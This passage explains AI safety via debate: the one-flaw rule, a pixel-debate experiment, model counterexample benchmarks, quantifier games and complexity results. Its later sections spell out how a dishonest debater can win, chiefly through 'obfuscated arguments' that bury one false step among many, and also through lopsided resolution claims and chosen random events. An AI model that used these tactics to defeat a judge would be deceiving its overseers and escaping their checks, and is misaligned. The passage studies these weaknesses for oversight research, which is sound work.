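The one-flaw rule is meant to keep debates short. Suppose a debater supports an answer with five points, each of which rests on five more, and so on for four layers. The bottom layer contains 625 points, and answering every point in the argument would take hundreds of statements. Under the rule, the opponent picks the point it considers weakest, the debaters pick the weakest part of its support, and after four such choices they reach the bottom. As in the Go example, the judge never hears most of the argument, but a strong opponent's choice is evidence that the other parts were no easier to attack.

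The rule also gives debaters a reason to leave out points they can't defend, since each one offers the opponent another way to win. In an ordinary argument, an extra weak point does little harm and may persuade somebody.

Human judges may find this unnatural. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a less convincing one, and Alice shows that the second was misleading. The judge may still want to side with Bob because of the first. They think judges may need explicit instructions for such cases.

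### Weak evidence that adds up

The one-flaw rule suits an argument that fails if any part of it fails, but many good arguments still hold when one part fails. Suppose a debater has five independent clues that a painting is a forgery: the pigment, the canvas, the signature, the brushwork and a gap in the record of owners. Each clue is three times as likely to appear if the painting is forged as if it is genuine. If the judge starts with even odds, the five clues together raise the odds of forgery to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%.

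Now the opponent shows that the signature is worthless as evidence. The remaining clues still give odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, so the judge should hardly change his mind. But under the one-flaw rule, he would have to award the debate to the opponent. An honest debater who builds a strong case from weak pieces of evidence could lose this way every time.

Irving and colleagues propose that in such cases debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. For example, a debater might say that a signature like this is three times as likely on a forgery as on a genuine painting. Finding a genuine painting with such a signature wouldn't refute this, because the estimate already allows for some, so the opponent would have to show that three is too high.

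This repairs the logic but makes the check harder. A judge can see that a program has returned the wrong list, but can't as easily tell whether a clue deserves a factor of three or two. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether such debates work, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The debate also depends on how the clues combine. In another part of their paper, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they arrive at a single consideration. Irving and colleagues don't know whether this works in general, but it works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent clues meet that condition, because the logarithms of their factors add up. But if the same careless laboratory analysed both the pigment and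 the canvas, the clues are not independent, and the total may be far too high even though each figure is right on its own. The opponent then has to attack an assumption of independence that the debater may never have stated.

Claims about averages have a related problem. To dispute the average of a large data set, the debaters would naturally split it into smaller sets, decide which one has the wrong average, and repeat until they reach a single entry. With a million entries, this takes about twenty rounds. The debaters also need to describe each subset in terms the judge can understand.

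### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

In the MNIST experiment, debaters could present only individual pixels as evidence. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then left it unchanged. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose the debaters' moves. For each move, it played out 10,000 possible continuations and scored them with the judge itself. The debaters could therefore predict exactly how the judge would react, and finding good evidence took almost no effort.

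The researchers ran the game with four pixels as well as six. When the liar had to declare a false digit at the start, the judge compared only that digit with the true one. Otherwise the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no fixed claim | Honest wins, fixed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
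| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater did better than random pixels in every version, but much of the gain came from holding the liar to one claim. With four pixels, this accounts for 25.5 of the 37 percentage points between random pixels and the best result, even though the scoring rule favoured the liar. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie succeeded.

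The fixed claim matters because a debater can't produce a counterexample until it knows what the claim is. If the liar has said "8", the honest debater only has to choose pixels that distinguish the true digit from an 8. Without that commitment, the honest debater has to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same two or three pixels, while the liar pushes the judge towards whichever one looks most promising.

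The order of play also mattered, because the second player can respond to what the first has revealed. With four pixels and no fixed claim, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

Debaters were not allowed to reveal black pixels, so the honest debater could not give the natural counterexample to "this is an 8". A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, since an 8 is roughly a 5 with two gaps filled in. The honest debater could immediately find a black pixel in one of the gaps, and the judge could have checked it quickly. But the allowed pixels gave little help, because nearly every stroke of a 5 also fits an 8.

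### How well language models break programs

Choosing a pixel is much simpler than inventing an input that breaks a program, which language models did poorly in early 2025. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave them 324 incorrect programs from coding competitions. The best model found failing inputs for fewer than 9% of the programs, although it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Evidently, a model that could write a correct solution couldn't always see where someone else's failed.

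Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) reported better results that June in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* They gave each model a problem and a faulty program, and asked for one input that would expose the fault. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time. It exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that were too slow. Two experienced competitive programmers averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems.

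Yang and colleagues also asked models to write test inputs without seeing any faulty program. A single input from Qwen3-32B caught 50.8% of the wrong programs, and a set of twenty caught 95.7%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 43.8% because they come from a different sample of programs, but they suggest that trying many inputs can make up for a lack of insight. A debater that can run the program can try twenty inputs in private and show the judge only one that works.

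In 2026, Shi and colleagues asked models to break buggy programs, and let them run each program and revise their attempts up to five times. The programs had passed one set of tests but failed a stricter one, so their bugs were well hidden. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs, but only 23.8% with its reasoning mode turned off. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%, and 46.6% when it couldn't revise.

Repeated attempts also help expose security flaws. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.4 attacked code that GPT-5.4 had written. It exposed a flaw in 20.2% of the tasks with one attempt and in 40.3% with ten to twenty attempts. Some of the code may have had no flaw to expose, so these figures are not directly comparable to the other success rates.

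The studies used different programs, tools and numbers of attempts, so the rise from under 9% to 64.8% does not measure progress on one test. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which can probably do better.

### How well they refute conjectures

Open conjectures are a harder test, since nobody knows beforehand whether a counterexample exists. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took 200 conjectures from randomly chosen recent mathematics papers and had GPT models try to prove or refute each one. When a model failed, a stronger one took over, for up to three rounds. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and the median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round. New copies of the same models reviewed the results and approved 84% of them, but no human experts checked them.

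Refuting 70 of 200 conjectures is impressive, but that fraction isn't a success rate, because many of the other conjectures are presumably true. The easy refutations came first, with 49 of the 70 counterexamples appearing in the first round and only six in the third, where proofs outnumbered them. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have had them on a standard list of things to try.

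Some of the counterexamples exploited careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. Another offered a graph with a single point and called it a "literal counterexample". The models often suggested an amendment that would save the conjecture, and Jenne and colleagues suspect that the amended version was sometimes what the mathematicians had meant. A judge in a debate would have to decide whether to hold a debater to the words or to the evident intention. Honest debaters will lose over slips if the judge always holds them to the words, but dishonest ones can revise their claims whenever somebody refutes them if the judge never does.

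Training can improve this skill. Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 practice problems by taking theorems with known proofs and deleting one assumption from each. For example, every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded. Without "closed" this is false, because 1/x is unbounded on the interval between 0 and 1 with the endpoints left out. Any counterexample to the shortened theorem must violate the deleted assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. The researchers could therefore give a model partial credit for an instance that violated the assumption, even if the model hadn't proved the rest. They checked the results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The trained model succeeded on its first try 47% to 74% more often, in relative terms, than the strongest model they compared it with.

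Recognising that a claim is false is a different skill from refuting it. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ask models to try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. A response gets full marks for saying that the statement is false, two thirds for admitting that it has no proof, and nothing for claiming to have one. A model that always admitted it had no proof would score 66.7%. On the editions from August to October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80.2% and 86.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored between 39.8% and 54.2%. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have a proof in 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 and said that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. A debater who says only that it can't prove a claim is being honest, but gives the judge no reason to reject the claim.

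The test may understate what these models could do as debaters, because the models are told to prove the false statement. *BrokenMath* (2025) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to prove the negations of false statements 97.7% of the time when told to do that instead. A model told to refute a claim would presumably look harder for a refutation than one told to prove it.

Some of the false statements also have no counterexample. One is that there is a finite group of odd order in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. A debater could not refute this by showing the judge individual groups with other probabilities, and would need a general argument about all finite groups of odd order.

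## Claims that mix "for all" and "there is"

Logicians explain "every" and "some" with games like the one about metals and solvents, in which two sides take turns picking objects. Irving and colleagues used the same idea in 2018 to work out which questions a debate could settle in principle.

### Quantifiers as moves in a game

Two players, a defender and an opponent, take a claim apart one quantifier at a time:

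- At "there is an x", the defender picks x.
- At "for every x", the opponent picks x.
- When no quantifiers remain, the claim is about particular objects. The defender wins if it is true of them, and the opponent wins if it is false.

The claim is true exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing that wins whatever the opponent does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* finds the idea in the work of the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who in 1898 explained the difference between "every" and "some" in terms of who chooses the object. Leon Henkin described a game of this kind in the late 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended it to other logical words. "And" works like "for every", so the opponent picks which of the two statements the defender must defend. "Or" works like "there is", so the defender picks, and "not" makes the players swap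 roles.

As an example, take three sorting programs and three test lists:

| | List 2, 1 | List 1, 1 | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | right | wrong | right |
| Program B | right | right | wrong |
| Program C | wrong | right | right |

Suppose the claim is "Some program handles every list." The defender moves first and has to commit to a program.

1. The defender picks program A.
2. The opponent picks the list 1, 1.
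3. The judge runs A on that list and gets the wrong output, so the opponent wins.

The opponent would have answered a choice of B with the empty list and a choice of C with the list 2, 1. The opponent can beat every choice, so the claim is false.

Reversing the quantifiers gives the claim "Every list has some program that handles it." The opponent now picks a list first, and the defender can answer with A for [2, 1] or the empty list and B for [1, 1]. The defender always wins, so this claim is true. Only the order of the choices has changed, which matters because whoever chooses second can respond to the first choice.

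In either game the judge looks at only one of the nine results in the table. As in Go, one game is good evidence only if both sides play well. For example, if the defender of the false claim picks A and a careless opponent replies with 2, 1, the defender wins.

If a game has a fixed maximum length and the players see each other's moves, one of them always has a winning strategy. This can fail when moves are hidden. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim is "for every x there is a y equal to x". The opponent picks 0 or 1, and the defender has to pick the same number without seeing it. The claim is true, but the defender can only guess. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both debaters speak at the same time, to remove any advantage of going first or second. A debater defending a "for every … there is" claim would then need a later turn to answer.

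Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed a similar game, in which a proponent asserts a claim and an opponent attacks it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* sets out the rules. If the proponent says that every object has some property, the opponent names an object, and the proponent must assert that this object has it. If the proponent says that some object has the property, the opponent can only ask which one.

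In dialogical logic, the players choose as they do in Hintikka's game, but nobody checks the facts at the end. The proponent may assert a basic statement only after the opponent has asserted it, and can therefore force a win only when the claim's logical form guarantees its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) notes that Hintikka's game instead relies on the ordinary notion of truth for basic statements. A debate before a judge is closer to Hintikka's game, because the judge eventually has to check something, such as a program's output.

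### From one witness to many rounds

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They then asked which questions H could settle with the help of more and more statements:

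| Statements | Formula | What happens | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | The judge answers alone | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | Alice shows a witness | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Alice makes a claim and Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) | Alice and Bob alternate n times | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …) | The debate gets longer as the question does | PSPACE |

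A complexity class is a set of problems that an algorithm can solve within certain limits. The classes with a fixed number of statements form the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the Computational Complexity blog, gives a good example of a problem in NP: deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try. But if Alice names 300 people, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs. Training on human ratings is similar, because one system offers an answer and a person checks it.

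Now suppose Alice says that the *largest* such group has exactly 300 members. Her list of names shows that a group of 300 exists, but it doesn't rule out a bigger one. Bob gets a turn to name 301 people who are all friends, and Alice wins if he can't. Her claim and the claim that Alaska is the best destination both have the form ∃x ∀y.

A claim moves up the hierarchy only when the speaker changes. In "there is an x and there is a y", Alice chooses both objects and can name them in one statement. When "for every" comes between two "there is" quantifiers, her second choice may depend on Bob's, so she has to wait for him to choose.

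Nobody has proved that the levels differ. Fortnow is confident that P and NP are different classes but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. If P and NP were the same, every level of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and a judge working alone with the right algorithm could answer any question that a fixed number of statements can settle.

### Counting primes by halves

Suppose Alice says that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20. There are actually 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. No single number refutes her, because she has given only a total. Bob can point out that 9 isn't prime, for example, but Alice never said that it was.

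Irving and colleagues describe a debate that solves this problem. Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that, and so on until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, 4 above | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, 2 above | 6 to 10 |
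| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 8, 1 above | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses.

Alice can't avoid being caught, because the two parts have to add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one part is wrong too, and Bob can pick it. She could have moved the error, for instance by claiming 5 primes between 11 and 20, but Bob would have picked that part instead. If she had said 8 at the start and split it correctly each time, she would have truthfully described every number Bob could reach.

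In the quantifier game, Alice's splits are "there is" moves and Bob's picks are "for every" moves. Each split makes Alice's claim more specific, until it is about a single number. The judge does four small additions and one check.

The debate saves many more steps when the numbers are larger. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 bits, and the debate reaches a single number after 100 splits. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of for counting the primes directly would need roughly 10¹⁵ steps.

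### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that this applies far beyond prime numbers. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

The proof is short because it uses the standard result that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a string of alternating quantifiers followed by a quick check. The judge performs that check, Alice chooses a value at each "there is", and Bob chooses one at each "for every". The answer is yes exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, so perfect play reveals it.

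The rewriting, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches in a footnote, also uses halving. Suppose the whole state of a computer, including its place in the program, fits into 40 bits. It then has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion. If it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state, and it will then loop forever. So any run that finishes does so within about a trillion steps.

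Alice claims that such a run ends in "yes", and the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the run.
2. Bob says which half of the run he disputes.
3. Alice states the contents halfway through that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After about 40 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks whether the computer really goes from one state to the next.

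Each extra bit of memory can double the length of the run but adds only one round to the debate. A judge with little time can therefore settle a question that takes an enormous computation to answer.

Debates of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with enough time can work through every possible debate one after another, storing only the one it is working on. *Debate is efficient with your time* and later papers build on the 2018 theorem, but the underlying idea is older. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from 1981 on "alternating Turing machines", theoretical computers that alternate between "there is" and "for every" choices.

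Halving keeps the debate short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead study how few bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more for its result and its two inputs. As with a long proof, one bad step is enough to refute Alice. The drawback is that Alice's record has to be as long as the computation itself.

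They prove that for every problem debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) had already shown that a judge who reads the whole question and may flip coins needs only a fixed number of bits from the debate, however long the debate is.

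### What the theorem assumes

Perfect play is a demanding condition. Suppose Alice says there are 8 primes up to 20 but splits them into 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 4. Bob picks the lower half and wins, even though her total was correct. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play perfectly. They hope that when debaters who come close fall short, they will have missed an argument rather than tried to mislead the judge, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

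The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and when the numbers have 100 bits, working this out is about as hard as the original problem. A debater with limited computing power may be sure that the total is wrong and still not know which half to pick.

Bob can sometimes find a counterexample by picking at random. Li, Xun and colleagues imagine that Alice defends a claim by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. If she says that two thirds of them do, and in fact no more than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on don't support the claim, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one that doesn't. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single wrongly counted paper is enough to remove her majority, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as one in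 50. Their protocol therefore also lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on individual papers.

If each paper leads to another round of the same kind, even a one in four chance falls to one in 64 after three rounds. The debate then has to run many times before Bob can expect to catch her.

The judge also has to get the last step right. If he thinks 9 is prime, Alice wins however well Bob played. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas people come with whatever abilities they have. They don't necessarily need a good memory, since the theorem still holds for a judge who can follow only a few statements at a time, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

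Halving a simulation works only if each state determines the next one. If the simulation includes chance, Alice can choose the random events to suit herself. She could claim that a coin landed heads a hundred times in a row, which is extremely improbable, but each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob can't point to any one of them as the lie. One could fix all the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to debate this way, and they leave the problem open.

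In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the whole comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's limited time does not, in principle, stop debate from reaching hard questions. It is much weaker evidence that a particular debate between real systems will end in the right verdict.

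### Halving in ordinary language

OpenAI researchers tried a similar procedure with people in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one often dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers therefore had each round focus on one disputed point from the round before, and let the final round decide the whole debate.

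This exposed a difficulty that doesn't arise in counting primes. "There are 5 primes up to 10" has only one meaning, but a 250-character claim about buoyancy may have several, and the dishonest debater could later pick whichever was most convenient. In terms of the quantifier game, the debater had made its choice without stating it.

The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it can't adjust its answers. A liar has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers approximated this with teams of two. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose witnesses are far too long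 to write out.

### "Eventually" claims

Some mixed claims have the form "there is an N such that P holds for every n ≥ N", or ∃N ∀n ≥ N P(n). They are hard to attack because the defender never says what N is.

The claim that the prime numbers eventually run out means that there are no primes above some number N. It is false, but if its defender doesn't name N, no prime refutes it, because N could always be larger. Popper's claim that "some later toss lands tails" is irrefutable for the same reason.

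In the quantifier game, the defender must name N first, which leaves a universal claim that the opponent can attack with one counterexample. If the defender names 1,000, claiming that there are no primes from there onwards, the opponent answers 1,009. If the defender names 10¹⁰⁰, the opponent can answer 10¹⁰⁰ + 267.

As with any named instance, the rules have to stop the defender from switching to another N afterwards. They may also need to discourage the defender from naming a needlessly large N. If an "eventually" claim holds beyond some N, it also holds beyond any larger N, so a cautious defender will be tempted to name an enormous one. The opponent then has to find a counterexample among enormous numbers, and the judge has to check it.

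Without the rule about naming N, an opponent needs infinitely many exceptions, since finitely many could all come before N. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Gasarch (2026) points out in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that this took infinitely many counterexamples, which he considers close to proving a "for all" statement.

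An "eventually" claim can also be proved without anyone knowing N. Sendov's conjecture says that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within distance 1 of the origin, then within distance 1 of each zero there is a point where the polynomial's derivative is zero. Mathematicians had proved this for polynomials of degree up to 8, and Terence Tao had proved it for every sufficiently large degree. But according to Gasarch, nobody knew how large the degree had to be, or therefore which degrees were left to check. Lech Mazur proved the full conjecture with the help of an AI tool in August 2026.

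### Asking both sides for a threshold

Sometimes both debaters make an "eventually" claim. Suppose a judge wants to know whether a submarine will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre. He has a physics simulator, and he trusts it to approach the right answer as its resolution gets finer. A simulation accurate to a nanometre would settle the question but might take ten thousand years, and the judge doesn't know how coarse a simulation he can safely use.

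One proposal is to have both debaters commit to a resolution. One claims that every simulation at 1 centimetre or finer will show that the submarine is watertight, and the other claims that every simulation at 1 millimetre or finer will show a leak. The judge then runs the simulation at 1 millimetre, the finer of the two. Both claims cover this run and predict opposite results, so it must refute one of them. If even this run is too long for the judge, the debaters can argue about it by repeatedly halving the part in dispute, as long as the simulation doesn't involve chance.

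The result doesn't prove the surviving claim, which also covers every finer resolution. A simulation might show a leak at 1 millimetre but not at a tenth of a millimetre. The judge relies on the losing debater to have named a finer resolution if it needed one.

A debater that expects to lose could exploit this by naming a resolution of one nanometre, which would make the simulation impractical to run. The debaters could first argue about whether such a fine resolution is necessary, but the proposal doesn't specify how to reward them for naming a reasonable one.

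## False claims that no cheap counterexample exposes

In the quantifier game, a debater defeats a false claim by naming the right object at each turn. For some false claims no such object exists, and for others it exists but nobody can find it.

### Existential claims with no short refutation

Suppose somebody has to make a and b each true or false so that all four of these conditions hold:

- a or b
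- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Logicians call such a set of conditions a formula, and a choice of values that meets them all a satisfying assignment. This formula has no satisfying assignment, because each of the four possible choices breaks one condition. A debater can show this by checking all four. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, far too many to list.

"This formula has a satisfying assignment" is an existential claim. One satisfying assignment proves it, but showing that one assignment fails does not rule out the others. Some false claims of this kind have short refutations. If a formula requires both a and not a, for example, a debater can point to those two conditions. But nobody knows a method that gives a short refutation for every formula without a satisfying assignment.

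Complexity theorists describe this difference with the classes NP and coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a judge can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP. "Does every assignment satisfy this formula?" is in coNP, because a single failing assignment shows that the answer is no. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, then for any method of proof the judge accepts, some formulas without a satisfying assignment have no short refutation.

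A debate can avoid the difficulty by requiring the dishonest debater to name an assignment, because any assignment it names will fail.

Having an opponent also helps when the honest debater defends a universal claim. For example, a debater might truthfully claim that a sealed device, which answers yes or no to any string of 100 bits, always answers no. The judge can try a few strings, but a device with a single exception would almost certainly give the same answers. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser which implies that, with some devices of this kind, a single advocate cannot reliably convince the judge of such a claim even when it is true.

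Human judgement resembles the sealed device, because people can answer questions but nobody can write out the rules they follow. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), this led researchers to study proofs with two debaters. An opponent who knows of an exception to a claim can name it.

### Counterexamples that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses it to show how a debater can know that a claim is false without being able to find the counterexample.

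There are quick ways to tell that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number n is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of the same sort show that RSA-2048 is not prime either.

The dishonest debater nevertheless says that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks a number X and argues:

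1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The debaters need to consider only factors up to the square root, since every number that isn't prime has a factor in that range. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the two statements is false, but not which one. If it could always tell which part of a range to challenge, it could find the factor in about a thousand choices, which would solve a problem that the best known methods can't solve.

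Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than finding factors. If nobody can find a mistake in the test, that is evidence the test is sound, whereas failing to find a factor shows very little.

Barnes and colleagues had described a more general version in their account of the 2019 debates. In it, the debaters argue over whether any string of bits has a certain property. The honest debater can prove that such a string exists, but neither debater knows which string it is.

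A counting proof can show that a claim is false without finding a counterexample. Given any 90 different whole numbers of up to 25 digits, there are 2⁹⁰, or about 1.24 × 10²⁷, ways to choose a group of them, but every group adds up to less than 9 × 10²⁶. There are more groups than possible totals, so the claim that every group has a different total must be false. The proof doesn't identify two groups with the same total, and finding them may take an enormous search. Yet 180 bits are enough to specify them, with one bit per number for each group.

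The dishonest debater says that no such string exists, because none begins with 0 and none begins with 1. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one splits it again by the next bit. Many strings may have the property, but they are so rare among the 2¹⁸⁰ possibilities that an honest debater who guesses which half to challenge will almost certainly end up at a string without it. The judge checks that string and sides with the dishonest debater.

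"No factor below X" and "no suitable string begins with 0" are both universal claims, so a single counterexample would refute either one. If either claim is false, it has a short counterexample that a judge with a computer could check in a moment, but an honest debater has to be able to find it first.

### Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

The OpenAI researchers who ran the physics debates wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early debates fell short even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Focusing each round on one disputed point made evasion harder, and cross-examination helped with ambiguous wording. But the dishonest debater could still win with an argument that neither side fully understood.

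One of the puzzles was to work out which of two pipes squirts water further. Beth Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster). This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

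Barnes and Christiano called such arguments "obfuscated". Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and a few bad steps are enough to make the argument invalid, but it is so long that neither can find them. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. It can build the argument as follows:

1. Start with the answer that needs defending.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
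3. Make sure that the claim would support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Do the same for each of these two arguments, and keep going.

Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false things that it can easily defend another.

An honest argument can look much the same to the judge. Experts often rely on instincts built up by working through many problems. To convince a layperson, they have to replace each instinct with explicit steps, and the result can be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments for some of the physics puzzles, and each had around 30 claims when less than half of it was expanded. On the individual claims at the end of a branch, the debaters' confidence differed by at most about four percentage points (100%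 versus 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

A dishonest critic can therefore attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain a flaw somewhere, which is also what an honest critic says about an obfuscated argument. Any step the judge checks will always be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

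In the comments on the post, one reader suggests that the debaters hold a separate debate about whether the argument is suspicious. Someone replies that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's only reason for suspicion may be that this way of approaching a physics problem feels messy, which is hard to defend in a debate.

The evidence for obfuscated arguments comes from a small group of researchers and contractors who were looking for ways to break debate. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, such arguments are possible for all the physics questions they studied, but they don't report how often judges accepted them. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still listed as an open question whether such arguments would appear in practice.

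### One flaw in 1,024 steps

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Let F be a false conclusion, such as "91 is prime", and let A be something that neither debater can settle, such as "the number of people in Paris right now is even". The dishonest debater argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is statement 2, because F is false. If A is false, it is statement 1, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can then split each statement in the same way, using two more unknown statements, B and C. This gives four steps, and again exactly one is false:

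| A is | And | The only false step |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | If B, then A |
| false | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| true | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| true | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

If A, B and C are independent and each 50% likely to be true, each step has a one in four chance of being the false one. A real judge would see that the population of Paris has nothing to do with 91, so a dishonest debater would choose claims that sound relevant.

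Each further round of splitting doubles the number of steps, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is false. An honest debater who knew at each round which half contained the flaw could reach it in ten choices. One who has to guess is right half the time, so the chance of ten right guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Repeating the debate doesn't help much. It takes about 710 debates to have an even chance of finding the flaw, and after 1,024 debates the chance is only 63%. A judge who read all 1,024 steps would be certain to come across it.

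Guessing works much better if the conclusion can be wrong only when many steps are wrong. If 256 of the 1,024 steps had to be wrong, a random series of choices would reach a wrong step a quarter of the time.

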